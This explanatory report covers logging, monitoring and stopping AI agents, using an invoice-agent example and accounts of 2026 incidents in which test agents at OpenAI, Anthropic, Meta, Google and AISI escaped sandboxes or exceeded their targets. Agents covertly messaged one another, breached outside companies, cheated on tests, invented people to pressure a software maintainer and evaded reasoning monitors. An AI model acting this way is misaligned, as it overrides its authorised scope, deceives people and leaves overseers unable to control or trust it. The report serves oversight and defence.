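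Mitchell and colleagues add that supervising a machine can make people worse at supervising it. Someone who stops doing a task and only watches a machine do it gradually loses the skill needed to spot mistakes, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. They also argue that oversight now falls almost entirely on users, who rarely get the means to carry it out. If a clerk approves two hundred payments a day and one goes to a fraudster, the log will show the clerk's name. The employer and the software vendor can then blame the clerk, although nobody working at that speed could realistically have caught the error. Laws that require human oversight could make this worse if companies comply simply by adding an approval button.

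These are good arguments against requiring approval for everything, but weaker ones against requiring it rarely. Kaptein and colleagues also say that approval alone doesn't scale, and that the agent may already have broken a rule before it asks for approval. They still consider approval valuable when a policy decides when to ask and gives the reviewer the relevant context. Choosing better what to review can also save a lot of work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems with almost the same accuracy when working alone. Reaching the same reliability target required people to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

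The evidence for selective gates is mostly indirect. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial tasks. Anthropic's testers answered many prompts in a row and could not phone a supplier to check. Their success rate was low even at the start of a session, which suggests that asking for approval less often would not be enough. The wholesaler's clerk should do better mainly because phoning the supplier produces new evidence about the bank account.

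The wholesaler can measure the share of bad requests the clerk catches by adding a false change of bank details to the clerk's queue every month or so, with the payment tool set to ignore it. This share can't be worked out from the approval rate. The clerk should know that such tests happen, and should be free to refuse or delay a payment without justifying it to an impatient manager. If several false requests get through, the wholesaler should change the form or the workload before replacing the clerk, since a new clerk would face the same form and workload.

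## What should be logged, and who can stop an agent in time?

An approval gate covers only the actions that somebody decided to gate. For everything else, the wholesaler needs a record of what the agent did, a way to detect problems in it, and a person or program that can respond. Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. In the fraud described earlier, the agent recorded its payment to the false account on 31 March, but nobody noticed the problem until the packaging firm phoned on 8 May, after the agent had paid the fraudster a second time.

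### What an entry should contain

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, propose a minimum of seven items for each entry in an agent's audit log. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has adopted their draft. The items are:

- the agent's identity
- the person or system it acts for
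- the tool or resource it uses
- the action it requests and whether the system allowed it
- the time, with a number that links related entries
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access, and the reason

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that this minimum omits the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. An entry that reads "prepare payment, allowed" would not show the wholesaler where its €4,200 went. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance written jointly by cyber security agencies from five countries, recommends also monitoring the agent's prompts, memory use and reasoning, and logging every change to its permissions.

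A full entry for the payment of 31 March might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | Entry 4,817, task 212, 10:02:14 |
| Agent | Invoice agent 2.3, with the versions of its model, harness and tools |
| Acting for | Accounts clerk, user 07 |
| Instruction | "Pay the March invoices" |
| Material read | Invoice and purchase order, both for €4,200 |
| Memory read | Supplier note of 3 March, written from an email |
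| Tool call | Prepare payment of €4,200 to account ending 7731 (number taken from the note) |
| Policy decision | Allowed under payment rules, version 3: amount matches purchase order, account not checked |
| Approval | None required |
| Result | Bank accepted the payment |
| Memory written | "Paid packaging firm €4,200, account ending 7731" |

On 8 May, an investigator could use this entry to trace the payment to the note, and the note to the fraudster's email. The entry also shows that the payment rules never checked the account, so the wholesaler would know which safeguard to add. Without the version numbers, nobody could tell later which model, harness and rules the agent was using that day.

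The approval field needs particular care because the agent's own software often fills it in. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a firm says that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. For one email, the agent's chat window records a click on "confirm", but the server that issues permissions has no record of issuing one. The click shows only that somebody using that account pressed a button. Kasselman and colleagues likewise don't accept such a click as authorisation unless the server has also issued a permission.

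### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own log can destroy evidence without meaning to hide anything. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that installs updates and can write to any file on a company's computers. A malicious employee asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both. Its guidance recommends giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete a log until a person reviews it.

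People can alter logs too, and chained hashes make such changes visible. A hash is a short code that software computes from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and changing a single digit gives a different one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for checking agents' actions from a separate machine, computes the hash of each entry from three things:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, contentₙ)

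Here H is the hash function, n is the entry's number and hₙ₋₁ is the hash of the entry before it. Real hashes are much longer, but with invented codes of four characters, three entries could look like this:

| n | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read invoice for €4,200 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Paid €4,200 to account ending 7731 | 7c1e | b83a |
| 3 | Wrote a note about the payment | b83a | 42f9 |

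Suppose someone later changes the account in entry 2 to the packaging firm's real one. The hash of entry 2 becomes e05d, which no longer matches the b83a stored in entries 2 and 3. If the forger replaces both stored hashes, the hash of entry 3 changes, perhaps to 19c7. A forger who can rewrite the whole log can make the chain consistent again, but its last hash will be 19c7 instead of 42f9.

That difference helps only if someone else has kept the original 42f9. The wholesaler could email the latest hash to its outside accountant every evening. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that when an organisation runs its own append-only log, others still have to trust that organisation.

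### A second record

Chained hashes also can't show whether an entry was true when the harness wrote it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added a hash chain to one harness's record and then made the harness omit or invent a message in each of 28 runs, and the chain passed verification every time.

Records can also be incomplete when nobody has interfered. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 ordinary runs. It had blocked those calls and recorded neither the model's request nor the block. In all sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined, only the harness wrote the record.

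Reading more carefully doesn't solve this problem. When the researchers altered one item in each of 115 records, the best-performing AI model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Groups of three human readers flagged 37% and 10%. The researchers then compared the harness's record with a second log, in which their sandbox recorded what passed between the harness and the model. In a separate set of runs, this comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

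The wholesaler's bank statement already provides a second record of payments. If a payment appears on the statement but not in the agent's log, the log is incomplete or someone else used the account. If a payment appears in the log but not on the statement, the log is wrong or the payment failed.

The bank's record also helps the wholesaler prove that its controls work. One unapproved payment of €8,000 disproves the claim that a clerk approves every payment above €5,000, but confirming the claim requires a record of every payment, made by somebody other than the agent or the team that runs it. Zhao proves, for a simple model of such audits, that an agent's own log can never confirm such a claim, because it may omit a payment that breaks the rule.

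But the agent's log and the bank statement would match for the payment of 31 March, because the agent did send €4,200 to that account. Finding the fraud requires checking whether the account is the right one.

### What monitors can detect

The simplest monitor is a fixed rule, such as "Raise an alert if a supplier's account differs from the one used last time." That rule would have flagged the 31 March payment within seconds. Monitors that use a model can look for problems nobody has written a rule for, such as an agent that suddenly starts reading hundreds of supplier records.

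Some of these monitors also read the written reasoning that many models produce as they work through a task. If the invoice agent writes that it will increase the figure on a purchase order to match an invoice, a monitor can raise an alert before the agent makes the change. A monitor that sees only actions would see an edit the agent had permission to make.

OpenAI uses a monitor of this kind on its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK, it reads their tool calls and reasoning after each session and assigns a category and severity within 30 minutes, and people then review the suspicious cases. Several monitors, including older models, read each run, according to a comment on *How we monitor internal coding agents*. This should help when one monitor has the same blind spots as the agent. Because the review happens after the session ends, it can't stop a bad payment made during that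 session, though it can prevent a later one.

### What monitors miss

OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning could not detect its agents breaking out of tests in July 2026 because they were not running on those tests. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. But OpenAI made that estimate after using what it knew about the incident to improve its monitoring, so a different kind of failure might be harder to catch.

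Written reasoning is also incomplete evidence, because a model can act on something it never writes down. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends using several independent monitors and raising an alert when an agent's behaviour doesn't match its stated intentions.

Anthropic's engineers describe two further limits. The first is that logs may not reveal when an agent has been manipulated. They write that if hostile text in a tool's output leads an agent to send data to an attacker, the log shows only a successful call that the agent was authorised to make. They therefore inspect tool outputs before the model reads them, even though this adds delay and misses some attacks. Their point applies most strongly to logs that record only the call. The sample entry above also records where the account number came from, which could help reveal the manipulation, but somebody would still have to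 suspect the payment and check the entry.

The second limit is a side effect of isolation. Many companies install security software that monitors the programs on each computer. When Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, this software detects the machine as a single process and can't inspect the activity inside it. Administrators can export Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. A company that chooses stronger isolation therefore depends more on the vendor's logs, though it can still monitor what crosses the boundary, such as network connections at the proxy and payments at the bank.

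### From an alert to a stop

On 19 July 2026, a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, the agents causing it had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors. Staff began stopping the agents' test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert and too late to protect the secrets.

Revoking credentials is often the quickest way to limit harm. If the wholesaler cancels the agent's own bank credential, the agent can't prepare any more payments even if it keeps running. This works only if the bank acts on the cancellation at once, so Kasselman and colleagues require services notified of a cancellation to stop relying on saved tokens and earlier decisions.

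Pausing a run stops the harness from making further tool calls but keeps the agent's state. This preserves evidence and lets the work resume after a false alarm. But a script the agent has already started may keep running unless the sandbox stops it too, and a payment already waiting at the bank will go out unless somebody cancels it.

Stopping one agent may leave others doing the same thing. The warehouse's agent may also have access to the note containing the false account number, and some agents start helper agents. The wholesaler therefore needs a list of the agents that share notes, credentials or a task. OpenAI is building tools that can halt every run of a given type of agent, workload or test at once.

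Undoing the agent's changes usually takes longest. After the July incident, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used to exchange messages. They also began rebuilding an entire cluster of computers, which is expensive but doesn't require a complete list of what the agents changed. The wholesaler could copy the log and the agent's notes as evidence, then restore its supplier records from a backup. It would have to ask the bank to recall the payment, and the recall might fail.

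Not every alert justifies stopping the agent completely. Khan and colleagues propose a scale of responses that starts with slowing the agent's tool calls and ends with permanent shutdown. They would also set a maximum time for stopping an agent, such as 200 milliseconds for a hospital agent that tries to open records without the patient's consent. They report no tests of these ideas, but one of the proposed responses, a read-only mode, would suit the invoice agent well because the agent could keep matching invoices with purchase orders while a clerk investigates.

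### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026, after staff had missed earlier warnings, OpenAI set a time limit for responding to severe alerts, which go to on-call staff day and night. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company expects staff to pause the activity that triggered an alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something concerning, so up to an hour could pass between the finding and the pause.

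The rule's main benefit is that uncertainty now leads to a pause. Without the rule, staff who are unsure can leave a run going while they investigate. On 19 July, the 30 minutes would have ended at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. But staff would also have needed to know which runs to pause, and they didn't connect the alert with the tests until later.

Thirty minutes is still long compared with the nine seconds an agent took to delete PocketOS's database. OpenAI is working on software to end test runs when the staff on call don't respond, and it eventually aims for fully automatic shutdown in severe cases. It has not given a date for this. It is still clarifying who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. OpenAI set the rule itself, so it can change it.

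The wholesaler has nobody on call at night, but it can delay the agent's payments, which can't be reversed once they are sent. If the bank holds them until four in the afternoon, an alert at 10:02 gives the clerk almost six hours to respond. Suppliers who allow thirty days for payment would hardly notice the delay.

### The costs of watching

Storage is a small problem for the wholesaler. If the agent calls the model ten times for each invoice, and each call contains 200 kilobytes of text, keeping everything for 400 invoices a month would take about 800 megabytes. A company whose agents complete 10,000 such tasks a day would collect 20 gigabytes in that time. Much of this is repetition, because the harness resends earlier text with each call, so storing only the new text would save most of the space. It would also make the log easier to search. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that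 long, repetitive logs make it harder to find the parts that matter.

A detailed log is also a new collection of sensitive information, including suppliers' bank details and everything the clerk asked the agent to do. The log should never contain working credentials, and Kasselman and colleagues cite existing advice to record a token's identifier or hash instead. Personal data is harder to leave out because investigators may need it, but the law may limit how long the wholesaler can keep it.

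Deleting an entry would break a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the private content and computing the chain from a hash of that content. The operator can then erase the encrypted text after a set period without breaking the chain. The log still shows that the agent requested a payment and that the system allowed it. A plain hash of something short, such as a phone number, gives little protection because anyone can try every possible number. The software should therefore add secret random text before hashing.

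Monitoring also takes computing power and staff time. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring requires roughly 20% extra computing. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for its most capable training runs.

A monitor with the same false-alarm rate as Anthropic's automatic reviewer would raise about 40 false alarms a day across 10,000 sessions. At 30 minutes each, these would take staff 20 hours to investigate. If only one session a day is harmful, staff will soon expect every alert to be false. It therefore makes sense for OpenAI to call staff at any hour only for the most severe alerts, although the response will be delayed if the monitor underrates a serious case.

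Automatic shutdown saves staff time, but some false alarms will interrupt the agent's work. For the invoice agent, an interruption delays a few payments, so the wholesaler can set its monitor to stop the agent on fairly weak evidence. A hospital that relies on an agent to summarise patients' records would need either stronger evidence before a full shutdown or a read-only mode that keeps the summaries available.

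## What happened when containment failed in 2026?

In 2026, agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into outside companies' computers while taking cybersecurity tests, which measure how well a model can attack a system. In a common type of test, called a capture-the-flag exercise, the agent must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Testers learn little about a model's skill if it refuses to attack, so they usually switch off some of its safeguards, which leaves containment as the main protection for outsiders.

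### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The most serious case began in training, two months before it harmed anyone outside OpenAI. In May, the company was training research models it did not plan to release. Many of the training tasks gave agents no internet access and no permitted way to contact one another, but their sandboxes could reach a shared service that supplied software packages. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note the next day and started leaving their own. OpenAI explains that they could do this without a security flaw because the company had given them all the same credential for the service. By 26 May, some agents had also found a way through the service to the internet.

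OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the agents reached Hugging Face. In late May, one team noticed an agent using the improvised message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and saw that its agents were exchanging messages through the package service, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. The agents had taken administrator rights over the service the day before.

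On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the package service. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although other staff had already seen it twice. Cybersecurity testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

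Some of these agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials, including some for the company's messaging platform, and copied private test data into a public dataset. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Agents also used accounts on four other services. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

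Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The decisive alert at OpenAI came on 19 July, six days after the main attack on Hugging Face, and concerned agents inside OpenAI's network. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July the two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July. That first account did not mention the warnings in May and June, which the company reported in August.

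### The safeguards OpenAI left out

OpenAI's customers use its models behind several protections that the test environment lacked. Classifiers block dangerous requests, standing instructions tell the model to stay within bounds, and an automatic reviewer checks risky actions. The classifiers had to be off because they would have blocked the test. The monitors that read the model's written reasoning were also off, which is harder to justify, since monitoring a model does not change what it can do. OpenAI estimates that these monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. Staff would still have had to respond better than they did on 27 June, when they traced an alert to the right test but let the test continue.

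After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often agents attack systems outside their task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the company found that using ChatGPT's usual harness and standing instructions can reduce the rate more than a hundredfold.

A hundredfold cut would not have been enough on its own. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board between 7 and 13 July. If the cut had applied to them evenly, about 12 would have remained, and they could still have built up a board, since the first one grew from a single note.

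### Tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before the incident none of OpenAI's models had ever answered 198 of them correctly. Those 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Reasoning time probably explains part of this difference. Agents that reasoned longer were more likely to join the message board, and agents rarely gave up on a hard task.

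The attack on Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores. Within four hours, according to Greenblatt, they had found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task. Some had read the test's published description and believed the scoring software would reject a flag obtained by cheating, so they spent days trying to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the software did not check for this.

The wholesaler's agent faces similar pressure, on a much smaller scale, whenever an invoice doesn't match its purchase order. It would be much less likely to alter the order if it had a permitted way to report that it was stuck.

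### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and began cutting its research sandboxes off from outside networks. It later removed the package service from that environment. Untrusted code written by agents must now run in virtual machines, with separate network controls around the sandbox and the wider group of computers. High-risk work can reach only a service that stores copies of internet material. OpenAI also restricted access to the research model and paused some of its other training.

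The company now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning during both testing and training whenever the model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. The 30-minute rule for severe alerts addresses the slow response.

OpenAI also looked for the origins of the behaviour in millions of records from training and testing. It identified four patterns:

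- cheating to earn a reward
- persisting with tasks that seemed impossible
- communicating without permission
- adopting goals from other agents

Training had rewarded some of this. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site's interface didn't allow it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received the reward. Such probing and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. OpenAI is now adding training that rewards agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and teaches them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

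### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day staff had found six runs, the earliest from April, in which Claude had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic could reach only two of the organisations at first, and neither had noticed.

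Anthropic had misunderstood its arrangements with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests. A set-up mistake left an internet connection open, so the agents did not have to break out of anything. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access and put no limits on where it could look for the flag. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every connection beforehand, or watching the logs during the tests, would have helped reveal the mistake sooner.

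The three models involved responded differently when they saw signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real, and it continued each time. It took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data, and Anthropic later added that it had deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early in the run it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then talked itself into believing that everything was simulated.
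- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic initially interpreted these incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, meaning that the test setup was more to blame than the models' own tendencies. The company was also somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped without being told to.

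### Anthropic's second assessment

In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of that reading. By then it had found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems, and nobody noticed for about seven months. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

The company's researchers then examined whether Mythos 5 had really mistaken the internet for a simulation. They showed each tool result from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly recognised such a sign in only about 1% of its steps. Next, the researchers restarted the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, with stronger evidence that the internet was real.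 The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed near 45%.

Telling the model outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, but in 22% of reruns it still looked for a simulated way to do it. Reminders about the limits of the task worked well but wore off quickly, and the real runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since.

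When the researchers restarted the internal research model's run, it usually continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic now faults its models for tending to interpret evidence in whatever way lets them continue the task, and for being willing to risk harm to finish it. It also found that the models kept to their assigned exercise, did not work with other agents and did not try to hide what they had done.

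Anthropic has since increased its monitoring, made its test environments more secure and set requirements for outside firms that test unreleased models with safeguards off. Its pre-release checks now include an exercise with a faulty network and no permitted solution. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Before doing harm, they always wrote in their reasoning that the setting was simulated. They were correct, so the 30% rate may not carry over to real systems.

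Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, caught this behaviour reliably. But a monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it too accepted the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated. This result is also relevant to OpenAI's remedies, which rely heavily on monitors that read reasoning.

### One testing firm, four developers

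Irregular's tests also led to break-ins by models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. OpenAI learned of its case from Irregular on 29 July (OpenAI, 2026). The fictional target again had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into that site and used credentials it found there. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data. It paused the tests and added safeguards to the environment.

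Meta disclosed its case on 5 August and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, in a statement quoted in CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. The model, Muse Spark 1.1, changed the breached company's internal systems, according to the Reuters report in The Korea Times' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing, The Information reports* (2026).

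Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May. It reportedly retrieved no information from them (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Google learned of the break-ins at the end of July but decided it did not have to tell the public (The Irish Times, 2026, *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*). It confirmed them in September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them.

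Irregular now says the breaches at all four developers were part of the same issue. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) interprets this as a problem with managing suppliers rather than with models. The shared issue means that the four cases are not independent failures of containment. It also means that none of these large developers noticed an open connection in tests of their own models until OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted people to look. If Anthropic's January incident had the same cause, the fault had existed for about six months.

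### The UK study and Kimi K3

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work in conditions close to those of a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models in late July 2026. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

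These figures are more informative than Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 because all of AISI's agents had an open connection. Anthropic does not say how many of its runs had one. But AISI's runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm. The activity began on 25 July, and a security alert about unusual data transfers revealed it on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

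AISI accepts that its own choices contributed. It had not reconsidered open internet access as models improved, and it did not monitor the tests live. A mistake in some prompts also led agents to believe the challenge had no permitted solution, though agents misbehaved in some runs without that mistake. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how agents could use the internet. AISI is adding detailed network controls and live monitoring, and will check that every task has a permitted solution. Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access.

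Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, left a sandbox during a test by the US firm Frontier Security but did not try to enter other companies' systems. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Frontier ran the test itself with AISI's free sandbox software. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an AI-written summary, attributes the escape to a configuration flaw. Kimi K3 is publicly available, so its containment depends on whoever runs it.

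### The cases compared

| Case | Barrier | Cause of failure | Time to detection | Harm | Change made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own tests | Sandbox with no direct internet access | Unknown flaws in a shared service, no reasoning monitors, warnings not acted on | Two weeks until one team saw signs, about ten weeks until the decisive alert | Break-in at Hugging Face, private code and data taken, OpenAI's own network compromised | Virtual machines, two layers of network control, compulsory monitoring, new training |
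| Anthropic, tests by Irregular | Sealed test network | Connection left open by mistake | Up to three months for three incidents, about seven for the fourth | Data and credentials taken, records deleted, malicious package on 15 systems | Requirements for outside testers, more monitoring, new checks before release |
| OpenAI, tests by Irregular | Sealed test network | Same issue | Until late July | One website entered | Irregular paused the tests and added safeguards |
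| Meta, tests by Irregular | Sealed test network | Same issue | Until late July | One company's internal systems changed | Safeguards at Irregular |
| Google, tests by Irregular | Sealed test network | Same issue | About two to three months | Three companies entered, reportedly no data taken | Safeguards at Irregular |
| UK AI Security Institute | Instructions on what to attack, with the internet open | Access left on deliberately, no live monitoring | Up to three days | Attempts to deceive real people, no harm found | Detailed network controls, live monitoring, checks on tasks |
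| Kimi K3, test by Frontier Security | AISI's free sandbox software | Configuration flaw | Found by the testers | No outside company attacked | – |

AISI detected its case unusually quickly. A general security alarm went off when data left the institute's systems, and staff stopped the tests as soon as they understood what the alarm meant. A comparable alarm went off at OpenAI on 27 June, but OpenAI let the test continue. In the Irregular cases, the evidence was in the logs for months before anyone searched them.

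### Operational error or misalignment?

Operational error is a strong explanation for what happened in the tests that Irregular ran. Models from four developers reached real companies because of one faulty environment, and Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. The testers had told the models to attack and had wrongly told them that everything within reach was part of a simulation. A human expert given the same briefing might also have attacked the wrong website, at least at first. Willison, whose two-model design CaMeL built on, likewise wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies".

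A false belief does not fully explain the agents' behavior, however, because correct information did not always stop them. In the reruns, it often stopped Opus 4.7, but it stopped Mythos 5 only when the model could not explain it away. At OpenAI, the agents had no open connection to mistake for part of a simulation. They made their own way out, and did so again a day after testing resumed. One agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning, but the attack went ahead. Another paused over harming real infrastructure, then resumed when a fellow agent posted "GO". Other agents saw the same message board and refused to take part.

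The term "misalignment" can suggest more than the evidence supports, though. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercise. OpenAI's case is less clear. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered credentials and access for the group, but this began as a search for test answers. The hundredfold drop with ChatGPT's harness suggests that the models' behaviour also depended heavily on their instructions.

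Operational mistakes therefore caused most of the openings, while the models' tendencies explain why agents used them and why some agents made their own. Better isolation is the quicker remedy and would have prevented most of the cases in the table, but it is a weaker remedy for OpenAI's case, where the agents broke through isolation that the company had tested. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect similar incidents as agents become more capable unless developers do more than improve security controls.

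These rates can't be applied to ordinary work such as the wholesaler's, because it never asks its agent to attack anything and keeps the model's normal safeguards on. But its agent may also get stuck on one invoice in a long queue and drift from an instruction it read hours earlier, so the wholesaler still needs the bank's list of permitted accounts.

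## Will containment hold as models become more capable?

Newer models will soon replace the ones that broke out of tests in 2026, and they will probably be better at breaking out. Barriers that hold today may therefore fail against next year's agents unless developers improve the barriers just as fast.

### Longer independent work

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks the length of the tasks an agent can finish on its own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Length here means the time skilled people take, so a model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take them two hours, though the model itself may need much less time.

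The longest horizon was about one hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which would make it ten times longer in a year:

2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to meet a barrier and look for a way around it. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a gap in its sandbox in each hour's worth of work. The risk is 0.1% for a one-hour task, 2.7% for a 27-hour task and 24% for a 270-hour task, even if the agent gets no better at finding gaps.

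Other results suggest that agents are less capable in ordinary work than these horizons imply. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal research. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

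These findings are only mildly reassuring about containment. Models do worst at work that requires judgement and improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer. Escaping a sandbox resembles the second kind of task, because an attempt either works or fails.

### Skill at finding flaws

Isolation software confines an agent only as long as the agent can't find a flaw it can exploit. Schneier quotes a tester who says ordinary virtual machines already aren't enough to contain some models.

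Models have also begun to find weaknesses in the mathematics that security software relies on. In July 2026, Anthropic published two results produced by Claude Mythos. *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, by the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), describes them as an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and an improved attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The second result does not break the full version of AES, which is harder to attack. But proxies, credentials and audit logs all depend on cryptography, so a serious break in a common method could weaken several safeguards at once.

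### Cooperation between agents

Most sandboxes isolate agents from the computer they run on, and developers pay less attention to what agents can pass to one another. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages through a service that all their sandboxes could reach.

In a later essay, *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Green considers what would happen if agents in ordinary use did the same. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. An agent worm could be just text that takes over an agent and makes it send the same text to other agents. OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will pass on such text, though Green knew of no case outside experiments. In a passage Willison quotes, Green argues that email, Slack and shared documents could connect people's personal agents just as the shared service connected OpenAI's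 agents.

A worm keeps spreading if each affected agent passes it on to more than one other agent on average. That number is

R = n × p

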